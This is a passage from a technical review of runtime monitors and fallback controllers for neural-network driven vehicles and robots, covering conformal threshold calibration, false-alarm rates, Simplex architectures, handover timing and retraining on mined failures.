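Guaranteeing a recall of 99.5% (α = 0.005) requires at least 199 failure examples. With 199 failures, k is 0.995 × 200 = 199, so the threshold is the highest score on the list. With 198 failures, 0.995 × 199 is 198.005, which rounds up to k = 199, but the list has only 198 scores. The monitor could then guarantee the target only by raising an alarm every time.

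*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to warning systems for robots and cars. Its proof gives a slightly looser bound, which requires more than 199 failures for the same target. The paper recommends using about one and a half times the minimum, which would be about 300 here, because a threshold that depends on a single extreme score can cause many false alarms. It also shows that, for monitors that use only the ranking of scores, the false alarm rate can't be lower than 1 − (n + 1)α. With 99 failures and a target of 99.5%, at least half of all safe situations would raise an alarm.

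In the main application, a program predicts where nearby cars will go, and the system warns the driver if one is likely to come too close. Most of the experiments used only about 50 dangerous situations for calibration. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and in many setups fewer than 1% of safe situations caused a warning.

The guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score causes more false alarms. If the score were random noise, a monitor with 99.5% recall would also flag about 99.5% of safe inputs.

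The guaranteed recall is an average over all possible calibration sets. With 199 independent failures and the threshold at the highest score, true recall would fall below 99.5% for about 37% of these sets and below 99% for about 14%. Engineers need 598 failures to be 95% confident that their own threshold gives a recall of at least 99.5%. Luo and colleagues compare their method with a general statistical bound that would require about 60,000 failures at this confidence, but that bound is very loose when misses are rare. The method's actual reduction in the number of failures needed is closer to a factor of three, from 598 to 199.

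Conformal calibration is a good choice when a requirement specifies the recall and engineers have enough representative failures. It doesn't use probabilities or weigh the harm of missed failures against that of false alarms, so engineers can't use it to decide whether 99.5% recall is worth the resulting false alarms.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose one image in 1,000 would lead to a failure, and the monitor has a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 images, there are 100 failures, of which the monitor flags 99. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 safe images, or 4,995. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, about 2%, are real.

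At 20 images per second, this monitor would raise one false alarm per second on average. Neighbouring images look alike, so the alarms would probably come in bursts, but an aircraft that stopped for each burst would make little progress. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1%.

A threshold can be right even if few of its alarms are real. With a fallback that never fails, acting on all of these alarms is better than ignoring them if a failure is more than about 51 times as bad as a handover. But the alarms closest to the threshold are usually the least likely to be real, so a threshold that raises fewer alarms could be better still.

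A monitor can also respond in steps. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, treat the threshold as a trade-off among missed failures, false alarms, delays and the workload of human reviewers. In their scheme, a first breach restricts what the system may do, a persistent breach switches it to a conservative controller, and a lasting high risk requires a human's approval. For example, a taxiing aircraft might slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarms continue. This makes false alarms less disruptive but may delay the response to a real one. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the scheme.

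### Thresholds with the best F1 score

Engineers without a recall target can choose the threshold with the highest F1 score on held-out data. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × real alarms / (2 × real alarms + false alarms + missed failures)

F1 is twice the number of real alarms divided by the number of alarms plus the number of failures. One more alarm therefore adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is real, 2 to the numerator. This raises F1 on average only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds F1/2, which is 42.5% at an F1 score of 0.85. Under the cost rule, with a fallback that never fails, a threshold of 42.5% would treat a failure as only about 2.4 times as bad as a handover. That ratio is far too low for an aircraft leaving a runway.

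Kapoor and colleagues compared F1 thresholds with conformal ones. Their monitor uses a pretrained network to convert the current camera image and a reference image into features. If the two sets of features are close enough, the monitor reports that an event is happening, such as a car reaching its goal. For the conformal threshold, they required the monitor to detect every frame of the event in 90% of new runs. They tested the monitor on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm.

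| Event | Recall, F1 threshold | Recall, conformal | Precision, F1 threshold | Precision, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches its goal | 83% | 93% | 87% | 79% |
| Car is close to an obstacle | 94% | 92% | 69% | 70% |
| Arm grasps an object | 99.9% | 88.3% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Arm places an object | 100% | 91.6% | 90.1% | 92.6% |

The paper presents the conformal threshold as the more cautious choice, and the first row supports this. In the other three rows, the conformal threshold had lower recall, including for the obstacle, where a miss matters most. This is to be expected, because conformal calibration can lower recall to the engineers' 90% target when the F1 threshold already exceeds it.

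Kapoor and colleagues calibrated the car's thresholds on 40 runs, which can support a target of at most 97.6%. A stricter target would have needed more data. Their events are also things that happen in the scene rather than controller errors, so the comparison illustrates how the two kinds of threshold behave but doesn't measure how well either would catch a failing network.

### Errors that the controller can tolerate

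Steering corrects many estimation errors, so *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) starts from the errors that the rest of the system can handle. The paper uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead with a model of the vehicle, carries out the first step and then plans again.

Their version of the taxiing task has a limit of 6 metres on either side of the centreline, and works as follows.

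1. The engineers choose a tolerance for the network's estimates, here 1.3 metres of offset and 7 degrees of heading.
2. At every step, the controller plans a normal route and a fallback route. The fallback route must keep the aircraft on the runway for any error within the tolerance, and end in a state that is safe without the camera. Here that means braking to a stop with only the measured speed.
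3. Both routes begin with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the rest of the fallback route is still available.
4. After an alarm, the aircraft follows the fallback route and doesn't return to the network.

The tolerance affects normal driving as well as handovers. If it allows the estimated offset to be wrong by 1.3 metres, the controller has to keep the estimate within about 4.7 metres to be sure the aircraft is within 6 metres, ignoring any movement while it brakes. With a tolerance of 3 metres, the controller would have to keep the estimate within 3 metres. A smaller tolerance would leave the controller more room, but the possible error would exceed it on more images, which would require more handovers.

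Planning the fallback route in advance can also change when a vehicle enters a dangerous area. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It slowed down until it found a fallback route that reached the far side. A version that looked for a fallback route only after its camera failed had to land on the road.

The monitor for the taxiing task is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the position estimate may be unreliable. Sinha and colleagues set the limit on this error by conformal calibration, using 100 runs in which the simulator supplied the true position. For each run in which the position estimate went out of tolerance, they kept the rebuilding error from the first moment this happened.

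The network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, while the test runs could include rain, snow or darkness. In a demonstration without the monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway. Over 900 test runs with the monitor, the miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting, and the false alarm rate was close to zero even with a bound of 5%. In the runs shown with a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would have left it if they had not stopped.

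The remaining handovers, just under 20%, were unnecessary for safety, although many of them may not count as false alarms in this study, where a false alarm is a handover in a run where the estimate never leaves the tolerance. An estimate can leave the tolerance without the aircraft leaving the runway. The system never switches back to the network, so each unnecessary handover leaves the fallback controller in charge for the rest of the run.

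The method requires a reliable model of the vehicle's motion and a state in which the vehicle can stay safe without the failed sensor. Engineers who have both can use the method to define an unacceptable error clearly before they calibrate the monitor. Each calibration run supplies at most one failure, so the 100 runs could not have supported a recall of 99.5%.

### Conditions that weaken the guarantee

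Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old failures and the new one is equally likely. A new environment can break this assumption. Sinha and colleagues include the effect in their bound on the miss rate:

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the risk setting of the calibration, n is the number of failures in the calibration data, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If the first two terms add up to 5% and TV is 10%, the monitor may miss up to 15% of failures. Engineers usually can't calculate TV, but they can make it zero by calibrating in the environment where the aircraft will operate, with the same controller in charge.

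Correlated frames make a data set look larger than it is. If an aircraft drifts towards a side marking for ten seconds, a camera taking 20 images per second records 200 images of the same failure. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by using the first bad estimate in each run, while Kapoor and colleagues use the hardest frame to recognise in each event. With one score per run, a 99.5% target requires 199 failed runs. If one run in 1,000 fails, collecting them takes about 199,000 runs.

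Engineers can collect failures much faster with the search methods described earlier, but the 99.5% then applies only to the kinds of failure the search finds. A search that favours fragile images will produce low resilience scores, so the resulting threshold may be too low to catch a stable error like the one caused by the side marking.

Correlation also matters after deployment. Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers each failure separately, so it may reassure an individual driver more than a company with a large fleet. If 200 aircraft get into trouble in the same storm, a recall of 99.5% could mean that one monitor misses its failure in every storm, or that all 200 miss theirs in one storm out of 200. Luo and colleagues found that misses were not strongly correlated in two sets of real driving data.

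Retraining the network changes both its failures and their scores, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. If retraining fixes 190 of the 199 failures in the calibration set, the nine that remain are enough to guarantee only 90% recall, even though the network has improved. Engineers have to find more failures of the retrained network before they can guarantee 99.5% again.

An adversary deliberately breaks exchangeability by looking for failures that score just above the threshold. If the score is the exact adversarial distance and the attack is smaller than ε, engineers can compensate by raising a calibrated threshold τ to τ + ε. The attack can't raise a failure image's distance by ε or more, so if the old threshold would have caught a failure, the new one still catches every altered version of it. Because the new threshold is also at least ε, the attack can't change the output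 on any image that isn't handed over. The correction causes more handovers on ordinary images, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who can exceed ε or choose which scenes the camera sees.

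## What takes over, and how early must it act?

A monitor can flag 99.5% of failures and still prevent none of them, because recall includes alarms that come too late for the fallback controller to help. How early the handover must happen depends on what the fallback controller does. For example, it needs enough road to stop if it brakes, or a free lane if it changes lanes.

### The Simplex architecture

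The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues has a high-performance controller, a safe controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Here the high-performance controller is usually a neural network, the safe controller is the fallback, and the decision module contains the runtime monitor. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the network if they find the states from which the safe controller can still recover and the decision module switches before the system leaves those states.

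*Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines these recoverable states using a backup set, a set of safe states where the safe controller can keep the system indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the safe controller can bring the system from there to the backup set within a fixed time without entering an unsafe state. For a car approaching an obstacle, the backup set could contain every state in which the car has stopped before reaching it.

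A state can be safe without being recoverable, as when a car hasn't hit an obstacle yet but is already too close to stop in time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore requires the backup controller to start before the system becomes unsafe or leaves the region where the backup works. Reachability analysis can find this region if engineers run it with the backup controller, not the network, in control.

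*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* applies the idea to a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The safe controller is a simple formula that pushes harder the further the pendulum is from its target. The recoverable states are those for which

xᵀPx < 1

where x contains the angles of the rod and arm and their speeds, and P is a table of weights. The left side is an instability index, which is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the edge of the region. In a simplified version with invented weights, the index could be (angle/10)² + (speed/50)². A rod that leans 8 degrees and isn't moving has an index of 0.64, so the network stays in control. If the rod also moves outwards at 40 degrees per second, the index is 1.28 and the safe controller takes over.

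The monitor computes the index every 2 milliseconds. It also hands over when the network's output is late, which could happen, since the slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. In a recorded test, a strong push made the network lose control, and the safe controller brought the rod back. The region deliberately leaves out some states from which the safe controller could recover, so some handovers happen earlier than necessary.

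### Why a correct alarm can be useless

The stopping distance of a car includes the distance it covers before the brakes respond:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 6 + 40 = 46 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm 40 metres from an obstacle. The alarm is correct, because the car is going to hit the obstacle, but it comes 6 metres too late to prevent the collision. The car travels 6 metres before it starts to brake, then slows to about 7.7 metres per second by the time it hits the obstacle, which makes the impact less severe.

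| Speed | Dry road, braking at 5 m/s² | Slippery road, braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3 + 10 = 13 m | 3 + 20 = 23 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 + 40 = 46 m | 6 + 80 = 86 m |
| 30 m/s | 9 + 90 = 99 m | 9 + 180 = 189 m |

An alarm fixed at 50 metres would be early enough in only three of these six cases. The threshold therefore has to change with speed, and engineers have to assume the worst braking they expect.

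The delay includes the monitor's own computing time. A test that takes 0.22 seconds, like the random-disturbance test of Levy and Katz, takes up 4.4 metres of travel at 20 metres per second. Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but at 20 images per second it adds 0.1 seconds, or another 2 metres.

### Looking ahead

A monitor that checks only the current state can also act too late, because the network's next action may take the system out of the recoverable region in a single step. The monitor therefore has to predict the state that action leads to. The pendulum's monitor skips this prediction because computing time was limited and the recoverable region was conservative enough that the problem never occurred in the tests.

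*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) includes the prediction and lets the monitor choose among several safe controllers. Its example is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The decision module runs every 0.05 seconds.

1. Predict the state that the network's proposed action would lead to.
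2. Check whether any safe controller could recover from that state, trying the one with the shortest recovery time first.
3. If one could, carry out the network's action and store the name of that safe controller.
4. If none could, reject the action and hand over to the safe controller stored one step earlier.

The last step works because the robot is now in the state that the module predicted one step ago, and the stored controller can recover from that state. This holds only if the prediction was right.

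In a simulation where the robot moved exactly as the model assumed, looking one step ahead was enough. When a fault reversed the steering, the robot stayed within 0.98 metres of its path. Jäger and colleagues then repeated the test in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the real robot.

| Prediction | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, real robot |
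|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Only the 15-step prediction kept the real robot within 1 metre in every configuration. The proof of recovery was valid for the model, but the model left out wheel slip and motor response time. Predicting further ahead compensated for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues found the right number of steps by trial, so the safety margin has been tested but not proven.

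One of the two safe controllers was slower but could recover from more states, and the other returned the robot to its path sooner. In the ideal simulation, having both gave the network slightly more freedom. The robot strayed an average of 0.44 metres from its path before the handover, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each controller was used alone. On the real robot, with a 10-step prediction, the robot broke the 1-metre limit in three of 43 handovers with both controllers available, and never with either one alone. The violations happened when the faster controller took over directly.

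In a final test, the high-performance controller was a neural network trained to copy a human driver. Over three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, with about one short handover per run.

### Returning to the network

If the system uses the same limit for handing over to the fallback controller and for returning, it may switch back and forth rapidly. For example, if the pendulum's index at successive checks is 0.98, 1.01, 0.97, 1.02 and 0.96, control changes four times with a single limit of 1. Alternating between the controllers can make the system unstable even if each is stable on its own.

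The usual solution is hysteresis, a stricter limit for the return than for the handover. The pendulum hands over at an index of 1 and returns to the network only below 0.1, so the sequence above causes one handover. The stricter limit also keeps the less capable controller running for longer. Jäger and colleagues tried return limits of 80%, 90% and 100% of their inner stable region and found no systematic difference, so the best gap depends on the system. They prevent rapid switching among the safe controllers by allowing a switch only to one with a shorter recovery time.

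These rules check whether the vehicle has recovered, but not whether the network is reliable again. Checking the vehicle is usually enough after a push, but if snow or a dirty lens caused the failure, the network will probably fail again soon after it regains control. Engineers can require the monitor's score to stay good for some time before the network regains control, or they can rule out returning control automatically, as Sinha and colleagues do for the taxiing aircraft. The Neural Simplex Architecture, covered in the next section, retrains the network while the fallback is in control.

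### Does braking at the alarm prevent collisions?

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) measured whether alarms came early enough to be useful. In its simulation, a one-tenth-scale car meets six other cars that cross its path. For each collision, the researchers calculated the last moment at which braking could still prevent contact, and counted an alarm as timely only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before that moment.

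Their monitor uses a by-product of model predictive control. At every step, the controller looks for the lowest-cost plan that obeys a distance rule for each nearby car. The calculation also produces a multiplier for each rule, which measures how much the cost would fall if the rule were slightly looser. In the simplest case, with an obstacle straight ahead, the multiplier is the difference between the acceleration the car would otherwise choose and the highest one the rule allows. If these are 1 and −3 metres per second squared, the multiplier is 4. If the car is stationary at the same distance from the obstacle, the rule may allow the full acceleration, and the multiplier is 0.

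Dual stress is a weighted sum of these multipliers over the planned steps. It measures how hard it is to escape, not just how close the other car is. In six pairs of tests, another car cut in with the same movement each time. The stress stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was free, and rose to about 14 when it was blocked.

Chahine and colleagues compared this signal with a group of 15 detectors based on distance, time to collision and required braking. They set the thresholds so that the signal and the group each raised false alarms in at most 10% of harmless training scenarios. The 2,000 new scenarios included 309 collisions that braking could have prevented.

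| Which monitor raised a timely alarm? | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Dual stress only | 85 |
| The 15 detectors only | 18 |
| Both | 128 |
| Neither | 78 |

All 78 collisions in the last row triggered an alarm, but the first alarm for each typically came 0.05 seconds after the deadline. A recall measure that ignored timing would have counted all of them as successes.

They then reran the 85 scenarios in which only dual stress had given a timely warning, and made the car brake fully from the moment of the alarm. This avoided 82 of the 85 collisions. They did not run a control arm in which the car brakes at moments without an alarm, so they acknowledge that they can't attribute the result to the alarm rather than to braking itself. The selection of cases also favoured a high success rate, because in all 85 the alarm had come before the calculated braking deadline. The rerun is good evidence that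 the deadline was accurate for a car with realistic tyres and brakes, but weaker evidence of how much safer the monitor would make ordinary driving, where the car would also brake for false alarms.

Chahine and colleagues repeated the comparison under eleven changed conditions without adjusting any threshold. In the original test, 27.5% of the preventable collisions had a timely warning from dual stress alone. This share stayed between 23.4% and 27.5% when they changed the car's grip, mass or motor and brake power, or added mild sensor problems. It fell to 19.8% with a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds, and to 17.0% when they combined this delay with noise and missing measurements. The delay also raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969. They report no false alarm rates for the changed conditions, so the unchanged thresholds may have been less suitable than these shares suggest.

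The choice of fallback mattered too. In a merging scene, giving way at the alarm was safe but did not increase the distance to the other car, while accelerating at the alarm took the car off the road. The signal needs about a second of observation, and it gave no early warning of a car that crossed faster than about 2 metres per second. All the other cars moved at constant speed, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

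### Stopping

Stopping is the simplest fallback to verify, but a stopped vehicle can't carry out its task. The second test system in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* is a wheeled rover that drives through a corridor using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the safe controller first limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and finally stops it. A person has to confirm before the network can drive again.

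The rover stopped in time when it drove towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the 0.1 seconds between LiDAR scans. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor because the safe controller limited its speed near the walls. The safety zones at the sides were kept small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They were adequate for the network's normal speed of up to 1 metre per second, but the paper doesn't report a sideways test at full speed.

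Stopping can be dangerous on a railway crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway or on an active runway, and a drone can't stop by switching off its motors. A stopped vehicle can also endanger others by blocking the road. Waymo's driverless taxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights on and held up traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests delayed the answers. A fallback that works for one car may therefore fail when a single event triggers it across a whole fleet.

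Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, show that a vehicle can drive safely and still fail at its task. They gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a forbidden area. The car completed its mission in about 44% of 108 runs, both without a monitor and with a Simplex design that checked only driving safety. When the monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, the figure rose to 73%. A monitor can protect only against the failures it checks for, and driving-safety checks can't detect these faults, so the comparison doesn't show that the Simplex design switched badly.

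### Controllers that keep the vehicle moving

A classical controller can continue the task at lower performance. The pendulum needs this because the rod falls if the motor stops. The main drawback is that a simple controller may recover from fewer states, so it must take over earlier. Jäger and colleagues still preferred a simple control law because it was easier to verify, and even then analysing one configuration took about 100 minutes on a laptop. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) proposes enlarging the set of recoverable states while the system runs, which would allow later handovers.

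Replacing the control law doesn't help if the fault is in perception. The taxiing aircraft already uses a classical steering law, and any other law would have received the same wrong estimates from the network.

A verified learned controller could combine good performance with some assurance. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) trained a network to follow a planned route past three obstacles. The paper certifies, at 99.9% confidence, that a new run will avoid the obstacles and reach the target. The certificate applies only to that route and its safe corridor, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary emergency.

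### A second perception path

A separate perception path can help when the network misreads the scene. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car with several AI perception models and an independent path without AI as their fallback. The extra path needs more hardware or computing and usually recognises less than the network does.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex. In that design, a classical program searches LiDAR data for obstacles and stops the car if the network has missed one. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

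y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. This condition sets a maximum safe speed. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle half a metre tall only within 30 metres. A car with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from at most about 15.9 metres per second.

Perception Simplex often stops the car unnecessarily because it detects obstacles without knowing which lane they are in. Synergistic Simplex adds the network's lane detection to the safety check. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest. The safety layer can also send the position of a missed obstacle to the network's planner. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it; otherwise, the car stops.

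Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator by making the network miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs per design.

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in own lane: route completed | Obstacle in next lane: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0% | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0% | 70% |

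No car hit the obstacle in the next lane, so the safety layer did not need to stop for it. Adding lane information prevented most of these stops. The second link needed a different simulator, because the driving network could not accept constraints from outside. In that simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its own lane, when the planner had begun to change lanes early enough. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both links in one system, and their guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

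Using the network's lane detection also makes the safety layer partly dependent on the network. Suppose a lane error causes an accident 20% of the time by itself, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error disables the safety check half the time. If both errors occur together, the accident probability is 92% for the network alone, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues don't measure these probabilities, though they call the added risk marginal. One bad input could cause both errors, because lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and LiDAR data. Bansal and colleagues treat the two as independent because neither uses the other's output.

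### Fallbacks that fail with the network

Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer must not rely on a processing step that also feeds the network's obstacle detection. If that step fails, it can make the network miss an obstacle and disable the safety layer at the same time. With the probabilities above, a missed obstacle would then cause an accident in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of cases, while a fully separate safety layer would have prevented these accidents.

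The rover has this weakness because its network and monitor both use the same three LiDAR distances, which come from the same program. If the scanner failed to detect a glass door, the network would drive the rover towards it and the monitor would raise no alarm. The simulated attack changed only the network's output, so it did not test this case. *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) makes the general point that perception-based emergency planning remains vulnerable to sensor failures and adversarial attacks. A later section covers attacks on the safe controller itself.

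Adding different sensors removes only some shared failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a calibration fault that shifts the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. Frozen or delayed data can also corrupt several measurements before the system combines them. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failures it covers, not by the number of sensors.

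A rare fault that affects both the network and the fallback can make them fail together much more often than their separate failure rates suggest. If each fails in 1% of runs, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 run out of 10,000. If a calibration fault defeats both in 1 run out of 1,000, they fail together about ten times as often, and improving either controller doesn't prevent the failures caused by that fault.

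Shared assumptions can have the same effect even when the sensors are separate. In the tests by Jäger and colleagues, the prediction and the safe region both relied on a model without wheel slip, so the monitor switched too late and the safe controller was less able to recover than the proof assumed. Similarly, a stopping distance calculated for a dry road is too short on ice. Sinha and colleagues' fallback for the taxiing aircraft doesn't need the camera, but it still needs the brakes to work as the model predicts.

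## What happens when the same failures drive both retraining and handover?

If a network is retrained on the same failures used to train its monitor, the monitor still reflects the old network's failures, even though retraining has changed where the network fails. Four studies from 2019 to 2024 used failures for retraining, handover or both, and newer work on robots examines parts of this problem.

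### Mining failures for the taxiing aircraft

Chakraborty and colleagues took the failures for both retraining and handover from a learned version of the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway. They trained a network, separate from the one that steers, to predict the aircraft's smallest margin to the runway edge over the next 10 seconds. Its inputs are the aircraft's offset, heading and position along the runway, the time of day and the cloud cover. States with a predicted margin of zero or less belong to the tube.

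Training doesn't require the correct margins in advance, because the training loss checks that the outputs follow the same backward calculation as an ordinary tube. Chakraborty and colleagues still had to render images for about a million states and run them through the steering network. Computing a tube took about 15 hours, including two for training. Simulating a full run from each of the million states would have taken about 70 days. They trained a separate tube for each of five runways, because training one tube for all five was unstable.

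Darkness hides the misleading side marking at Grant County, but it also hides the centreline about 80 metres further on. The tubes showed that the aircraft fails there at night from states that are safe in the morning. Cloud cover made little difference, because averaging the pixels removes most of the colour change it causes. The aircraft also failed from fewer states on the left of the centreline, where the camera on its right wing has a better view of the line.

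Once the tube is finished, software can label images automatically. It picks a random state and random conditions, renders the image, and labels the image a failure if the state lies in the tube.

### Calibrating the detector

Their monitor, which they call a failure detector, is a standard image classifier that they fine-tuned on 240,000 of these images. It scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely the image is to lead to a failure. The training images showed three runways (Grant County, Atlanta and Eielson in Alaska) in the morning and at night. Chakraborty and colleagues then tested the detector on evening images of those runways and of two that were not in the training data, Newark and San Francisco. The training data had no evening images.

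An uncalibrated detector would raise an alarm at a score of 0.5. Conformal calibration on held-out images from the training conditions, with a target recall of 99.5%, lowered this threshold to 0.019, so an image with a score of 0.02 raises an alarm.

| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy | Recall, Newark, clear sky | Accuracy, San Francisco, clear sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, uncalibrated | 98.0% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 84.8% |
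| Calibrated on training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 98.1% | 72.3% |
| Recalibrated with samples from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |

Calibration cut the share of missed failures from 2.0% to 0.8%, but the added false alarms raised the share of misclassified images from 5.7% to 10.2%. At San Francisco under a clear sky, the calibrated detector misclassified about 28% of images. Nearly all of these errors were false alarms, since its recall was 99.9%. These figures come from randomly sampled states, many of which an aircraft following the centreline would rarely visit, so they don't measure the false alarm rate of an ordinary run.

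Chakraborty and colleagues did not expect the 99.5% target to hold exactly in the evening, because their calibration images came from other times of day. They claim that the calibrated detector reached the target on the three training runways, but in their results it did so for only three of the six combinations of runway and weather. Recalibration with samples from the test conditions brought the mean up to the target. Four of the ten combinations still fell short, the lowest at 98.5%, because the guarantee covers the average over all conditions, not each runway separately.

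Most of the remaining errors were near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different outcomes. The detector also missed failures on a test runway with yellow lines. These lines cause the steering network to make errors, but none of the training runways had them.

### Signals that did not match the failures

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the tube with three other ways of deciding which images are dangerous. One was the size of the estimation error, which, as described earlier, is a poor guide to what happens to the aircraft. An ensemble of five steering networks also did poorly, because all five agreed on a wrong estimate in some states that led to failure and disagreed in some safe states near the centreline.

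The third alternative, SCOD, estimates uncertainty from the network's weights. For each image, it calculates which small changes to the weights would affect the output most. If these are very different from those that mattered most for the training images, the training data probably contained little that resembles the new image. SCOD matched the tube better than the other two signals but still missed many failures in one half of the state space. As with the error-based labels, adjusting the limits did not remove the mismatch.

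The comparison shows maps for only one set of conditions and gives no recall or false alarm rates for the alternatives. It also treats the tube as ground truth, and the detector's labels come from that same tube. Simulated runs confirmed the mismatch only for the error-based labels. It is therefore uncertain how much better the detector is than the alternatives.

### Two fallbacks and one round of retraining

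Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks. In one, the aircraft keeps its steering law but replaces the network's estimates with noisy position data, such as a GPS receiver might supply. They simulated this data by adding random errors to the true offset and heading, with standard deviations of 1 metre and 1 degree. These errors change the steering angle by about 0.86 degrees on average (√(0.74² + 0.44²)). The failure region shrank a lot, but the study gives no figure. The simulated errors were independent from one moment to the next, so they largely cancelled out, whereas real positioning errors can persist for much longer.

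The other fallback lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second at every alarm. With it, the failure region shrank from 25.75% to 14.83% of the state space, a 42% reduction. The detector slowed the control loop from 33 cycles per second to 25, which is still fast enough for taxiing.

The speed reductions are so small that, at 25 alarms per second, an aircraft starting at 5 metres per second needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. If it pointed 10 degrees outwards and never turned back, it would drift 8.7 metres sideways over that distance. The fallback therefore depends on the steering to correct the heading while the aircraft slows.

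Two features of the calculation may make this fallback look better than it is. If the second tube also covers only 10 seconds, an aircraft that slows down and leaves the runway after 12 seconds counts as safe. The study's equations of motion also make the turning rate independent of speed, so the simulated aircraft turns more tightly as it slows. A real aircraft with its wheels at a fixed angle turns more slowly at lower speed.

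Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the network on its original training data plus repeated copies of failure images from Grant County in clear weather, in the morning and at night. One round of retraining shrank the failure region by 20%. The error of the network's estimates fell by 10% on 125 random runs at Atlanta, which contributed no images to the retraining.

The retrained network also failed from some states that the original had handled safely. At Atlanta, one of the remaining failures involved another runway merging from the right, which none of the added images showed. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest further rounds of retraining but carried out only one.

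They never tested the retrained network together with the detector and a fallback, and the two reductions can't be added because they may overlap. Suppose both apply to the same failure region of 25.75%, and retraining causes no new failures. If the slow-down fallback prevents every failure that retraining removes, the combination leaves a failure region of 14.83%. If the two prevent entirely different failures, it leaves about 9.7%. New failures that the detector doesn't recognise would make either result worse.

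### Using attacks only for the handover

In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem by leaving the original controller unchanged. They assume engineers can't see or alter its internals, so they use the information from the attacks only to build a detector and a fallback.

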